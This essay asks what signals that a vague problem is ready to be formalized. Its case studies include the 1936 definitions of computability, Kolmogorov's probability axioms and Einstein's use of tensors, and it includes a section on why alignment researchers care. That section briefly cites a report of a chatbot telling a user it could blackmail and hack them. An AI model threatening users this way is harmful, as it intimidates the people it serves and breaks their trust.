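# Signs that a vague scientific problem is ready to be formalized

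## What formalization is and what would count as a sign of ripeness

Formalization replaces an informal concept or question with a mathematical definition or statement that people can reason about exactly. For example, in 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon defined the amount of information in a source of messages as its entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability of each message. With logarithms to base 2, a toss of a fair coin carries 1 bit, and a toss of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten carries about 0.47 bits. The definition has lasted, and researchers now use it without defending it, as Levine (2026) does in *Math for AI safety* when explaining to mathematicians how language models learn.

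"Life" has no generally accepted definition. In *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) asked 68 researchers from biology, physics, computer science and engineering to define life in about three sentences, or to argue that nobody can. The answers varied widely, with no sharp divisions between them. John von Neumann described life as a computational system that copies itself and passes on variation, while NASA uses "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Viruses and prions (infectious proteins) have some of the usual features of life but lack others, and some scholars think the search for a definition is misguided.

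A researcher facing a new vague problem would like to know which of these two it resembles. Here, a problem is ripe if someone could soon find a lasting formalization of it with the means available. Several features of a problem are reputed to be signs of ripeness, mostly because they appear in the histories of famous successes, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

### Stating, accepting and solving

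When people say a problem has "become mathematical", they often conflate three events: someone states the problem precisely, other researchers come to accept that the statement matches what they had meant, and someone solves the problem as stated. These events can be decades apart, and researchers may never accept a precise statement or solve the problem it describes.

A famous mathematical conjecture usually has a precise statement that everyone accepts, but no proof. For *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, AI Impacts took conjectures from Wikipedia, recorded when mathematicians had posed and settled them, and found that the data fit a half-life of 117 years. People may remember hard conjectures better than easy ones, which would inflate the figure, and the data end in 2020. AI systems have since begun to settle such problems. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 to work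 on the theory of AI safety, cites the refutation of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

Even in mathematics, stating a problem can take work separate from solving it. Erdős left some of his problems ambiguous, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects them, had to work out the most sensible version of each, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from "open" to "solved", some only because someone had found or checked an older proof.

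A precise definition can exist without being accepted. Two research traditions define "goal" exactly, for example, but neither definition has become the standard one. Levine, who wants definitions of "goal" and "belief" exact enough to measure whether an AI system has either, starts from these two. In economics, an agent's goal is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each possible course of events, and the agent acts to maximize the expected value of u. In one school of theoretical neuroscience, the goal is a probability distribution g over observations, and the agent acts to make its observations unsurprising under g. If u is the sum of log g over the observations, minimizing expected surprise is the same as maximizing expected utility. But the neuroscientists' agent also values learning about the world for its own sake, while the economists' agent values information only as a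 means.

Exactness on its own may be fairly easy to achieve. *Deconfusion* means clearing up a muddled concept, and *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* describes how a researcher doing this can be tempted to hurry to an ad hoc definition and study its properties with relief, without ever checking that it fits the idea that prompted the work. The author admits to having done this. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed criteria for judging the fit, but it cannot be proved within the formal theory.

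### From philosophy to mathematics to engineering

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, gave a simple account of how a problem moves from philosophy to math to engineering. *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* uses causation as its main example. For centuries philosophers argued about how people can learn what causes what, and slowly made concepts such as probability and counterfactuals more precise. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed that data can sometimes reveal causal relations without an experiment. Engineers then wrote software that extracts such relations in seconds.

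Pearl represents causes as arrows between variables. Each variable has a mechanism that sets its value from the variables pointing into it, and an intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. This is enough to distinguish causation from correlation. In Levine's example, seeing smoke is evidence of a fire, but making smoke with a smoke machine doesn't make a fire more likely.

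A reader commenting on MIRI's post pointed out that the biologist Sewall Wright had already formalized and solved a special case with linear effects and Gaussian noise. Wright did that work around 1920. Checking whether a sign came before the formalization of causation requires a date for the formalization, and the candidate dates are about seventy years apart.

Muehlhauser's middle stage also covers both stating a formalization and accepting it, and one of his own examples shows that people can disagree about accepting a formalization that has been precisely stated. Solomonoff induction is a precisely defined method of prediction that uses every computer program that could have produced the data so far, giving shorter programs more weight. Some sophisticated thinkers had declared the problem of induction solved. Muehlhauser disagreed, for reasons he called subtle and did not spell out. He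 concluded more generally that people are good at turning mathematics into engineering and much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". A handful of cases can't establish that, though it seems plausible.

He was more hopeful about "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's idea that players who know they reason alike should cooperate. The mathematical version uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Each FairBot's choice depends on a proof about the other's, but Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two FairBots will cooperate. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if S has a proof,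 then S is true" for some sentence S, it can also prove S. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". If S has a proof, each program will find the proof it needs and cooperate, and the system can verify this. So S has a proof, and both FairBots cooperate.

The theorem is not in doubt, and researchers have since checked this style of argument by computer. Still, Muehlhauser wrote only that Hofstadter's idea "seems" to have become mathematics. Whether Hofstadter had in mind cooperation between programs that read each other's code is a question about acceptance, which Löb's theorem doesn't address.

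### The candidate signs

Histories of science and researchers' own advice suggest about six signs. The best known is independent discovery, where people unaware of each other's work arrive at the same definition or at definitions that turn out to agree. Another is that the mathematics needed to write the definition already exists, perhaps because others built it for a different purpose. Researchers may also have collected clear cases and awkward counterexamples that any definition must sort correctly. People who explain the concept differently may still give the same verdicts about cases. Someone may need an exact notion in order to build or measure something. Finally, there may be a theorem that singles out one definition by proving that only one object, up to trivial changes, meets a stated list of requirements.

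Some signs of ripeness are leading, meaning that an observer could notice them before a formalization succeeds. Others are lagging and appear only once a formal definition exists or has won acceptance. Theorems that single out a definition seem to be mostly lagging signs. Levine recounts John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions behaves as if maximizing the expected value of a utility function, which is unique apart from its scale and zero point. To prove this, they first had to represent preference as an ordering of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes), and by then much of the formalizing was done.

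It is harder to say whether independent discovery is a leading sign. Several logicians published definitions of computability in and around 1936, and the agreement between their definitions was impressive, but no one could have seen it until the definitions existed. A few years earlier, an observer could have seen only that several people were working on the same question, which is probably much more common than independent agreement. Examples, demand and available mathematics look more promising as leading signs. However, someone who already knows the outcome may pick out the examples that mattered and forget the rest, and hindsight bias (the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known) makes this selection feel natural.

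### A test for signs

Scholars of diplomacy ran into this difficulty with the word "ripeness" too. One theory of peacemaking holds that warring parties negotiate seriously only when the moment is ripe. The theory is empty if the only evidence of ripeness is that serious talks began. Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, replied that researchers can look for two signs of a ripe moment whether or not a settlement follows: both sides believe they are in a painful stalemate, and both believe a negotiated way out is possible. Leaders' statements and casualty figures are evidence of these beliefs.

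That is the right kind of answer, but it's easy to slip into judging ripeness in hindsight. Zartman cites Chester Crocker, the American diplomat who mediated between Angola and South Africa. Crocker dated the ripening of that conflict to the second half of 1987, but he published this judgment in 1992, when everyone knew that the mediation had worked.

A sign that a problem is ready to be formalized is useful only if people can see it beforehand and it is more common before successes than before failures. The likelihood ratio is the sign's frequency before successes divided by its frequency before failures. A ratio of 1 means that the sign carries no information about whether formalization will succeed.

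Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of vague problems receive a lasting formalization within twenty years, and that some sign precedes 60% of the successes but also appears in 20% of the failures. Out of 1,000 problems, 100 succeed and 900 fail. The sign appears in 60 of the successes and 180 of the failures, so 60 of the 240 problems that show it succeed. Seeing the sign therefore raises the chance of success from 10% to 25%. Its absence lowers the chance to about 5%, since only 40 of the 760 problems without it succeed. The sign's likelihood ratio is 3 (60% divided by 20%).

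If the sign still preceded 60% of successes but appeared in only 5% of failures instead of 20%, seeing it would raise the chance of success from 10% to 57%. If it appeared in 60% of failures too, the chance would stay at 10% and the sign would be useless. A historian who studies only successes can estimate how often the sign precedes them, given enough cases, but can't learn how often it appears in failures. That would require listing the vague problems that showed the sign but were never successfully formalized, and people seldom write histories of those.

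The definition of life would belong on such a list. Biologists have plenty of examples and hard borderline cases. Synthetic biology and the search for life on other planets create a demand for a definition, and thermodynamics and the theory of computation provide mathematics for writing one. One case can't show how often this happens, and life may yet get its definition, but the case does show that three of the supposed signs can be present together for decades without success.

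In the invented example, two signs that each have a ratio of 3 would together raise the chance to 50%, but only if neither makes the other more likely among successes or among failures. Practical demand probably does produce examples, because engineers who try to build something run into cases nobody had thought of, so counting both signs at full strength would count some of the evidence twice. The test is also hard to apply to recent work, because a formalization has to last to count as a success, and nobody can yet say whether a definition from five years ago will.

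### Why alignment researchers care

Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* reports a working definition of AI alignment as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack them, which nobody had intended. Fuller definitions add the AI's goals and values, but scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals, if any, current systems have. The intentions that count may be those of developers, users or society, and *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) treats the many definitions as distinct concepts. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that people can too easily reconstruct the intention after seeing the result, and that they should fix the target in advance. There are also formal proposals, such as *Alignment via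 Generalization* (2026), which defines the problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that a model learns from, but none is generally accepted.

Ripeness matters to these researchers largely because they think time is short. Muehlhauser borrowed Nick Bostrom's phrase for such work, "philosophy with a deadline", and Resolution thinks superintelligent AI may arrive within a few years. Its founders also note that research takes more than proving clearly stated theorems, and suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. If AI systems can prove much of what people state, a bad choice of what to state wastes more effort than it used to. The funding is also no longer small. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

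Levine's survey is meant to recruit mathematicians and presents open problems that need no background in AI safety. Not everyone thinks the field has many such problems. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), an online discussion of what mathematicians should do now, one participant recalled that MIRI had mostly given up on solving its technical agenda in time, and another judged many of the field's problems either ill-defined or too hard. The second participant's example was reasoning about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Before anyone can prove a theorem about such reasoning, someone has to say which properties it should have, and the participant thought that even listing them would take philosophical progress.

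## The definitions of computability in 1936

For more than two thousand years, mathematicians could recognize a procedure without a definition of one. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is a procedure because anyone can follow its steps without ingenuity and reach the answer. Mathematicians needed a general definition only when they began to suspect that some problems have no procedure. By the end of 1936, four exact definitions were in print, and they turned out to cover the same functions. This is probably the best-known case of independent discovery in the history of formalization, so we should check how independent the discoverers were.

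### Hilbert's decision problem

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure to decide in finitely many steps whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid. First-order logic is the language of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists", and a formula is valid if it stays true whatever its other terms mean. "If everything is red, then something is red" is valid, while "if something is red, then everything is red" is not. Soare (2008) reports in *The Interplay Between Computability and Incomputability* that Hilbert called this the fundamental problem of mathematical logic. It seemed that a solution would provide a mechanical way to settle every mathematical question.

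Hilbert's decision problem could have been answered positively without a definition of "procedure", because someone could have produced a procedure and others could have checked that it worked. Shagrir explains in *Effective Computation by Humans and Machines* that a negative answer is a claim about all procedures, including those nobody has thought of, so proving it required an exhaustive account of what procedures can do. John von Neumann doubted in 1927 that the procedure Hilbert wanted existed, but he had no idea how to prove that it didn't.

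By 1936, mathematicians had already defined one exact class of calculable functions, the *primitive recursive* functions. The value of such a function at n+1 is calculated from its value at n, using simpler functions of the same kind. Addition is an example: x + 0 = x, and x + (n+1) = (x + n) + 1. But this class leaves out some calculable functions. To show this, list the definitions of all primitive recursive functions of one variable as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and define a new function d by d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. A person can calculate d, but it differs from each fₙ at n, so it is not primitive recursive. Logicians call this a diagonal argument. In 1928 Ackermann also published a specific calculable function that is not primitive recursive.

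Any proposed definition of "calculable" would have to survive the same attack.

### Four definitions

The earliest of the four definitions came out of Alonzo Church's failed attempt, at Princeton, to build a system of logic as a foundation for mathematics. Church needed a notation for functions. In his notation, λx[x² + 1] names the function itself rather than its value for a particular x. Applying it to 3 means substituting 3 for x, which gives 10. Church's student Stephen Kleene studied the part of the system that contains only variables, λ and the application of one formula to another.

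Numbers then have to be formulas too. The number 2 becomes λfx.f(f(x)), which means "apply f twice", and 3 becomes "apply f three times". The formula λnfx.f(n(f, x)) adds one to a number. Given the formula for 2, it applies f twice and then once more. A function is *λ-definable* if some formula, applied to the formula for each number n, reduces by repeated substitution to the formula for the function's value at n.

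Kleene (1981), in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, recalled that nobody had guessed how much this small system could do. By early 1932 Church had nearly convinced himself that it couldn't subtract one. Kleene found a way in a dentist's office. He represented triples of numbers as formulas and repeatedly replaced (a, b, c) with (b, c, c+1). Starting from (1, 1, 1), this gives (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on. From the second step on, the first number is one less than the number of steps. Kleene went on to λ-define every calculable function that he and Church could think of, and Church began to suspect that all calculable functions were λ-definable.

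Kurt Gödel presented the second definition, *general recursive functions*, in lectures at Princeton in the spring of 1934. He took the idea from a 1931 letter in which the French logician Jacques Herbrand suggested calling a function recursive if it is the only solution to some set of equations. Gödel added the condition that, for any arguments, substituting numbers for variables and equals for equals in the equations must yield exactly one value.

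It is easy to see why he needed the extra condition. Among functions from whole numbers to whole numbers (counting from 0), the equation f(n) = 2f(n+1) has only one solution, the function that is always 0, because each value must be divisible by 2, 4, 8 and so on without end. But someone who tries to calculate f(0) from it gets 2f(1), then 4f(2), then 8f(3), and never reaches a number. Gödel's condition rules out this equation as a definition. It allows the following equations, a simplified version of Ackermann's:

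A(0, n) = n + 1
A(m+1, 0) = A(m, 1)
A(m+1, n+1) = A(m, A(m+1, n))

We can find A(1, 1) by first using the second line to get A(1, 0) = A(0, 1) = 2. The third line then gives A(1, 1) = A(0, 2) = 3. Every value can be computed in finitely many such steps, but the function grows too fast to be primitive recursive.

Alan Turing, a mathematician at Cambridge, started from a person calculating with pencil and paper, which is what "computer" still meant in 1936. *Turing and Post on Computability* (Epstein and Carnielli, 1989) reprints the passages in which he asked what this person can do in a single step. The person can use only finitely many symbols, since an infinite supply would include some too alike to distinguish. Even 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are hard to tell apart at a glance. Turing allowed only finitely many states of mind for the same reason. At each step, the person sees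 a limited number of squares on the paper, changes at most one symbol and shifts attention only a limited distance. What happens next depends only on the state of mind and the symbols in view.

For readers uneasy about "states of mind", Turing offered written instructions as a substitute. He supposed that the person stops after every step, leaves a note explaining how to continue, and forgets everything.

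A *Turing machine* does the same job with a tape divided into squares and a finite table of instructions. A machine with two states can calculate one third in binary. In the first state it prints 0, moves right and enters the second state. In the second state it prints 1, moves right and returns to the first. The tape fills with 010101..., the digits of 1/3 after the binary point.

Emil Post, in New York, described a worker in an endless row of boxes. The worker can mark an empty box, erase a mark, move one box right or left, and check whether the present box has a mark. A finite numbered list of directions governs the work. If n marks to the right of the starting box stand for the number n, these directions add one:

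1. Move right, then follow direction 2.
2. Check the box. If it has a mark, follow direction 1; if not, follow direction 3.
3. Mark the box, then follow direction 4.
4. Stop.

### Equivalence and the failed refutation

In 1936, Church and Kleene published proofs that the λ-definable functions are exactly the general recursive ones. Turing outlined a proof that his machines compute the λ-definable functions in an appendix to his 1936 paper, and gave the details in 1937. Post wrote that he expected his formulation to be equivalent, but he didn't prove it. Kleene later adapted Turing's machines to work more like Post's worker, with numbers as blocks of marks, and his 1952 book completed the proof that this version is equivalent to the others.

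A theorem of Kleene's helps explain why the definitions agree. Gödel had shown in 1931 how to give every formula and proof a code number, and Kleene did the same for calculations. A primitive recursive function can check whether the number y codes a complete calculation of f(x). So one can find f(x) by trying y = 0, 1, 2 and so on until a number passes the check, and then reading off the result. Primitive recursion plus one unlimited search therefore covers every general recursive function, and the same method works for λ-formulas and Turing machines. The converse holds because each system can carry out primitive recursion and unlimited search.

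This makes the agreement a little less surprising. Systems that work by simple finite steps and can search without limit tend to define the same functions, however differently they are written. The proofs show that the choice of notation made no difference, but they can't rule out that all the definitions share an assumption that makes them too narrow.

When Church proposed that the λ-definable functions were all the calculable ones, Kleene tried to refute him with a diagonal argument. The formulas can be listed as F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on, and d(n) defined as one more than the value of Fₙ at n, so d would seem to differ from every function on the list. The same argument had worked against the primitive recursive functions, which have a value for every number. But some λ-formulas never reduce to a number, so a person calculating d(n) might wait forever, and no procedure can pick out the formulas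 that always give an answer. If d may lack a value at some numbers, d can itself be on the list, say as F₇. Then d(7) has no value, and there is no contradiction. Kleene became a supporter of Church's proposal overnight.

Once "procedure" had an exact meaning, mathematicians could use the diagonal argument to prove that some problems are unsolvable. A later version of Turing's proof starts from the assumption that a machine H can determine whether any given machine eventually stops when run on its own description. Someone could then build a machine D that takes a machine's description, uses H, and stops if that machine would run forever on its own description but runs forever if it would stop. Given its own description, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so H can't exist. For any machine, one can also write a first-order formula that is valid exactly when the machine stops. A machine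 that solved Hilbert's problem could therefore be used to build H, so no machine can solve it.

Church had reached the same negative answer slightly earlier, using recursive functions. Both proofs answer Hilbert's question only if the formal definition includes every procedure.

### Gödel's change of mind

Gödel had arrived in Princeton in the fall of 1933. When Church proposed around March 1934 to identify the calculable functions with the λ-definable ones, Gödel called the idea "thoroughly unsatisfactory", by Church's account. Church replied that if Gödel offered any definition that seemed even partly satisfactory, he would prove that λ-definability included it. At the time, Gödel suggested writing down axioms for the accepted properties of calculation and working from those.

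Gödel's lectures on general recursive functions came soon afterwards, but he didn't see them as his answer. In a 1965 letter he wrote that in 1934 he had not been at all convinced that his concept covered every possible recursion. A footnote to the lectures does suggest that suitable recursions might capture everything that a finite procedure can compute, but Gödel called this a heuristic principle and added that nobody could prove it, since "finite computation" had no definition.

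Church announced his thesis publicly in April 1935, more than a year after formulating it, and by then he had replaced λ-definability with Gödel's recursive functions. *Step by Recursive Step* (2014) discusses both the delay and the switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* points to a footnote in which Church says that the λ-calculus alone would have sufficed with few changes, so his reasons for switching can't have been purely mathematical. He was probably responding to Gödel's doubts. Kleene also switched, which he attributed to the "rather chilly receptions" audiences had given λ-definability.

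Changing the definition didn't convince Gödel. Church's main argument, as Shagrir reconstructs it, begins by equating a calculable function with one whose values can be proved in some formal logic. If every step in such a proof is recursive, so is the whole calculation. But Church assumed without argument that the steps are recursive. Someone who suspects that some procedures aren't recursive can equally suspect that some single steps aren't. In *Computability and Recursion*, Soare calls Church's assumption the argument's fatal weakness. Turing's analysis replaced the assumption with reasons based on what a person can see and remember.

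Gödel wrote in 1968 that he "was completely convinced only by Turing's paper". Soare says that Gödel accepted Turing's analysis at once, which may be right, but there is less evidence for when he accepted it than for the fact that he did. The earliest endorsement is in lecture notes that his editors could date only to the 1930s, and a securely dated one comes from 1946. Kleene reports that the logician Martin Davis thought the equivalence proofs and Kleene's own theorem about searches had also helped to persuade Gödel.

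### How independent were they?

Church, Kleene and Gödel did not work in isolation from one another. Kleene took Church's course in the fall of 1931. That same fall, von Neumann lectured in Princeton on Gödel's new incompleteness theorem (roughly, that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable). Kleene studied Gödel's paper at once, and he later helped take the notes of Gödel's 1934 lectures. The two Princeton definitions have separate origins, since Herbrand's letter dates from 1931 and λ-definability was complete by the fall of 1933. But Gödel developed Herbrand's idea soon after rejecting Church's, and Church and Kleene then worked on connecting the two definitions.

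The evidence that Turing worked independently is much stronger. He heard Max Newman lecture at Cambridge in 1935 on Hilbert's problem and Gödel's theorem, and gave Newman his solution in April 1936. Kleene says that Turing learned of the Princeton work just as he was ready to send off his manuscript, and then added the appendix on equivalence. The London Mathematical Society was reluctant to publish because Church had already submitted similar material, until Newman persuaded it that Turing's approach was different enough. Turing went to Princeton to study under Church only after this. He had found his answer on his own, though his question and some of his tools came from Hilbert and Gödel, as Church's had.

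The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* received Post's 1936 paper on 7 October, and an editor's note says that Post wrote it entirely independently of Turing. This seems right, and the resemblance between Post's worker and Turing's is striking. But Post had read Church's 1936 paper. He cites particular pages of it in his footnotes and says he expects his formulation to be equivalent to recursiveness. Its agreement with Church's definition is therefore weaker evidence than its agreement with Turing's, since Post already had Church's definition in mind.

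Post had already worked on the problem in 1920–21, while on a fellowship at Princeton, when he studied the logic of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* as a set of rules for rewriting strings of symbols. He reduced a wide class of such rules to a simple form, in which a rule removes a fixed string from the front of an expression and adds another at the end. For example, a rule that removes "ab" and adds "c" turns "abba" into "bac". Post conjectured that systems of this kind can generate any set of strings that a finite process can generate. He used a diagonal argument to find an unsolvable problem and a form of incompleteness, about ten years before Gödel's theorem.

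Post didn't publish because he thought the conjecture needed a psychological analysis of the mental processes involved in mathematics, which he never completed. He published the reduction in 1943, but the full account, which he wrote around 1940 from his early notes, appeared only in 1965, after his death.

On a strict count, there were three largely separate routes to a definition of computability: Post's in 1921, Princeton's in 1931–34 and Turing's in 1935–36. Post's early work was the most independent, but nobody at the time could have used it as a sign that the problem was ready to be formalized.

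### Confluence, or Turing alone?

Robin Gandy, a logician who had been Turing's student, saw a "confluence of ideas" in the work of 1936. Wilfried Sieg, partly in work with Davis, applies the same word to Post and Turing, who in his view arrived at an identical notion of mechanical calculation but made different claims for it. Turing argued that his notion was adequate, while Post offered his as a working hypothesis that needed "continual verification" and might in time become a natural law about human mathematical powers. Post complained that Church had hidden a discovery by calling the identification of effective calculability with a formal notion a definition. Sieg concludes that Post did not have Turing's thesis.

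Soare is more critical of Post, and objects when Kleene and others write that Post's 1936 contribution was essentially the same as Turing's. Post didn't prove his definition equivalent to another, and gave no hint of a *universal machine*, a single machine that can imitate any other from a description of it. He also didn't prove Hilbert's problem unsolvable, which he thought Church had already done. Most important to Soare, Post didn't explain why his worker can calculate every function that a person can.

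All four points are correct, but the missing explanation matters most. A universal machine and an unsolvability proof are uses of a definition, and Post's paper was only three pages long. Post did want "psychological fidelity", and planned wider and wider versions of his system that he hoped to reduce to the first, but he gave no argument that the worker's five acts are enough. Sieg agrees with Soare about this, and Gandy thought Turing's argument counted as proving a theorem. So Sieg, Soare and Gandy disagree less than the word "confluence" suggests. They agree that Turing justified the definition in a way that the others hadn't, and differ mainly over how much credit to give for reaching the same formal notion without that justification.

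Soare's view works less well as a history of what persuaded people. A failed refutation convinced Kleene before Turing had written anything on the subject. In 1944 Post wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that recursive functions match the informal concept, but he did not single out Turing's analysis. Turing listed three kinds of argument for his definition: a direct appeal to intuition, a proof that it agrees with another definition, and examples of large classes of numbers that it covers. Agreement between definitions persuaded some of the people best placed to judge, but apparently it was not enough on its own to persuade Gödel.

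### What an observer could have seen

- 1928: Hilbert and Ackermann had stated the decision problem in print. Mathematicians had a large stock of procedures, a theory of primitive recursion, and Ackermann's proof that this theory left out something calculable. There was no general definition to assess, and Hilbert was still insisting in 1930 that mathematics had no unsolvable problems. Gödel's code numbers, which the equivalence proofs would need, were three years away. Post's results were in his private notes.

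- 1934: Someone in Princeton could have seen two exact definitions, a long run of calculable functions that Kleene had managed to λ-define, and his failure to find a counterexample. The same person would have heard Gödel reject Church's proposal, and would have learned that spring that Church's larger system of logic was inconsistent, although its λ-calculus survived. Someone elsewhere would have seen very little of this. Church had not announced his thesis, the equivalence proofs were not yet in print, and Turing had not yet heard Newman's lectures.

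- Late 1936: Church's and Kleene's equivalence proofs were in print, and Turing's paper appeared in two parts, on 30 November and 23 December. A reader who also had Post's paper could compare four definitions, with proofs or an outline of a proof connecting three of them. This was the first time that any outsider could see the agreement. Gödel's securely dated endorsement of Turing's analysis was still ten years off.

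## Mathematical tools that arrived before the definitions

The *enabling mathematics* of a formalization is the existing theory needed to write it down. Its recent arrival might be a leading sign that a problem is ready to be formalized. For example, Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 definition of probability relies on measure theory, which nobody began to build until the 1890s, so a mathematician of 1850 would have understood little of it. But the same mathematician could have followed the definition of a Turing machine, which uses almost no advanced mathematics.

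### Probability and measure

For two centuries, mathematicians defined an event's probability as the number of equally likely cases that favor it, divided by the number of all cases. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for axioms instead, like those of geometry. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2003) describes early replies that fell short. In 1904 Rudolf Laemmel gave the multiplication rule only for independent events and didn't explain independence. In 1907 Ugo Broggi, a student of Hilbert's, assumed that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive events add up, and claimed that this must then also hold for infinitely many events.

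Broggi was wrong that if probabilities add up for two sets with no member in common, they must also add up for an infinite sequence of such sets. One counterexample is the density of a set of positive whole numbers, which is the limit, as n grows, of the fraction of the numbers up to n that belong to the set. The even numbers, for example, have density 1/2. The densities of two sets with no member in common add up, as probabilities should. But each single number has density 0, while all of them together have density 1.

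The infinite case matters because some important events involve infinitely many trials. In 1909 Émile Borel argued that in an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses, the fraction of heads approaches one half with probability 1. Rules for combining finitely many events can't give this convergence a probability, since it depends on the whole infinite sequence.

Borel had already founded measure theory, in the 1890s, by extending the idea of length to complicated sets of numbers. For example, we can list the fractions between 0 and 1 and cover the first with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, and so on. The intervals have a total length of at most ε, which can be as small as we like, so the fractions have length 0. Henri Lebesgue built a theory of integration on this idea in 1901–02. Johann Radon extended it in 1913 from length and volume to other ways of distributing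 a quantity over space, and in 1915 Maurice Fréchet noticed that most of Radon's reasoning works on any set, even a set of functions.

Kolmogorov's axioms concern a set E of possible outcomes and a collection F of subsets of E, which he called random events:

1. F is a field: unions, intersections and differences of events in F are also in F.
2. F contains E.
3. Each event A in F has a probability P(A), a number that is at least 0.
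4. P(E) = 1.
5. If A and B have no outcome in common, P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B).
6. If each of the events A₁, A₂, A₃, ... contains the next, and no outcome belongs to all of them, then P(Aₙ) approaches 0.

Given the first five axioms, the sixth is equivalent to saying that probabilities also add up over an endless list of mutually exclusive events. Density doesn't satisfy it, because the set of numbers greater than n has density 1 for every n, but no number belongs to all of these sets. Kolmogorov said that he was limiting himself "arbitrarily" to models that satisfy the sixth axiom, because researchers had found this useful. He didn't argue that the axiom must be true.

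### Conditioning on an event of probability zero

The usual formula for the probability of B given A is P(A and B)/P(A), which is undefined when P(A) is 0. In the late nineteenth century, Joseph Bertrand devised a puzzle that shows why this matters. If you choose two points at random on a sphere, how likely are they to lie within 10 minutes of arc (a sixth of a degree) of each other?

The region within 10 minutes of the first point covers about 2.1 millionths of the sphere, which gives one answer. Bertrand then reasoned that we may as well suppose we know the great circle through both points. That circle contains 2,160 arcs of 10 minutes, and two of them touch the first point, so the answer is then 2/2,160, or about 926 millionths. He thought both answers equally valid.

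Borel explained the mistake in his 1909 textbook. The second point has probability 0 of lying on any particular circle, so the calculation should use a thin bundle of great circles through M. The bundle is narrow near M and widest 90 degrees away, which makes the second point less likely to be close to M. The width at an angle θ from M is proportional to sin θ, so the probability of lying within θ of M is (1 − cos θ)/2. For 10 minutes of arc, this again gives 2.1 millionths.

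Kolmogorov turned this kind of reasoning into a definition. Suppose an observer measures a quantity u that determines which circle through M contains the second point. The conditional probability of an event B is a function q of u. For any range of values of u that has positive probability, the average of q over that range must equal the probability of B given that u is in the range, as given by the usual formula. In 1930 Otton Nikodym had proved a theorem that guarantees that such a function exists and that any two such functions agree except on a set of probability 0.

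On this definition, a single circle has a conditional distribution only as a member of a family of circles. Someone who learns that the second point lies in a thin band of constant width around a great circle through M should treat arcs of equal length on the circle as equally likely, and Bertrand's second answer is then correct. None of the earlier systems of axioms could express the difference. The definition still left some problems, and in 1948 Jean Dieudonné described a case in which the conditional probabilities don't fit together into a probability distribution.

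### Dating the tool for probability

Fréchet said in 1937 that all the elements for the axioms had come together in 1909, when Borel brought infinite addition into probability. Shafer and Vovk think that even in 1915 the time was "not yet ripe" for a general theory of probability on spaces of functions. Fréchet had an integral for such spaces but, as Theophil Hildebrandt complained in 1917, only trivial examples to use it on. Norbert Wiener supplied a serious example in the early 1920s, the random motion of a particle in a fluid.

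Kolmogorov sketched most of the mathematics in an essay dated January 1927. By his own later account, it lacked only the general treatment of conditional probability and of infinite products (needed for endless sequences of trials). He began writing the book in November 1932 and published it in 1933, 31 years after Lebesgue's work, 18 after Fréchet's and 3 after Nikodym's. Someone could have written the six axioms in 1915, but the chapter on conditional probability, the newest part of the book, needed Nikodym's theorem of 1930.

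### Tensors and gravity

Albert Einstein proposed in 1907 that a uniform gravitational field has the same effects as a steady acceleration. By 1912 he was trying to extend this idea to all gravitational fields and all kinds of motion. At some point that year he began to represent gravity by the coefficients g in a formula for the interval ds between neighboring points of space and time:

ds² = Σ gᵢₖ dxᵢ dxₖ

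There are ten independent coefficients at each point. Einstein wanted equations for them that would keep the same form under any change of coordinates. This case fits less well than probability does, because he was looking for a physical law as well as an exact version of an idea.

The mathematics for writing equations that hold in all coordinate systems already existed. Bernhard Riemann described curved spaces of any dimension in 1854, Elwin Christoffel added methods of calculation in 1869, and Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita published a full calculus in 1901. Its objects, now called tensors, have components that change by a fixed rule when the coordinates change. Each new component is a sum of multiples of the old ones, so a tensor whose components are all 0 in one coordinate system is 0 in every system. If two tensors are equal in one system, their difference is 0 there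 and therefore in every system, so the tensors are equal in every system too.

Einstein didn't know this work. He moved to Zurich in the summer of 1912 and asked Marcel Grossmann, a geometer and friend from his student days, for help. *Einstein Against Singularities* (2024) reports Einstein's recollection that Grossmann searched the literature and found it. In October Einstein told the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that he had gained enormous respect for mathematics, whose subtler parts he had until then considered a luxury.

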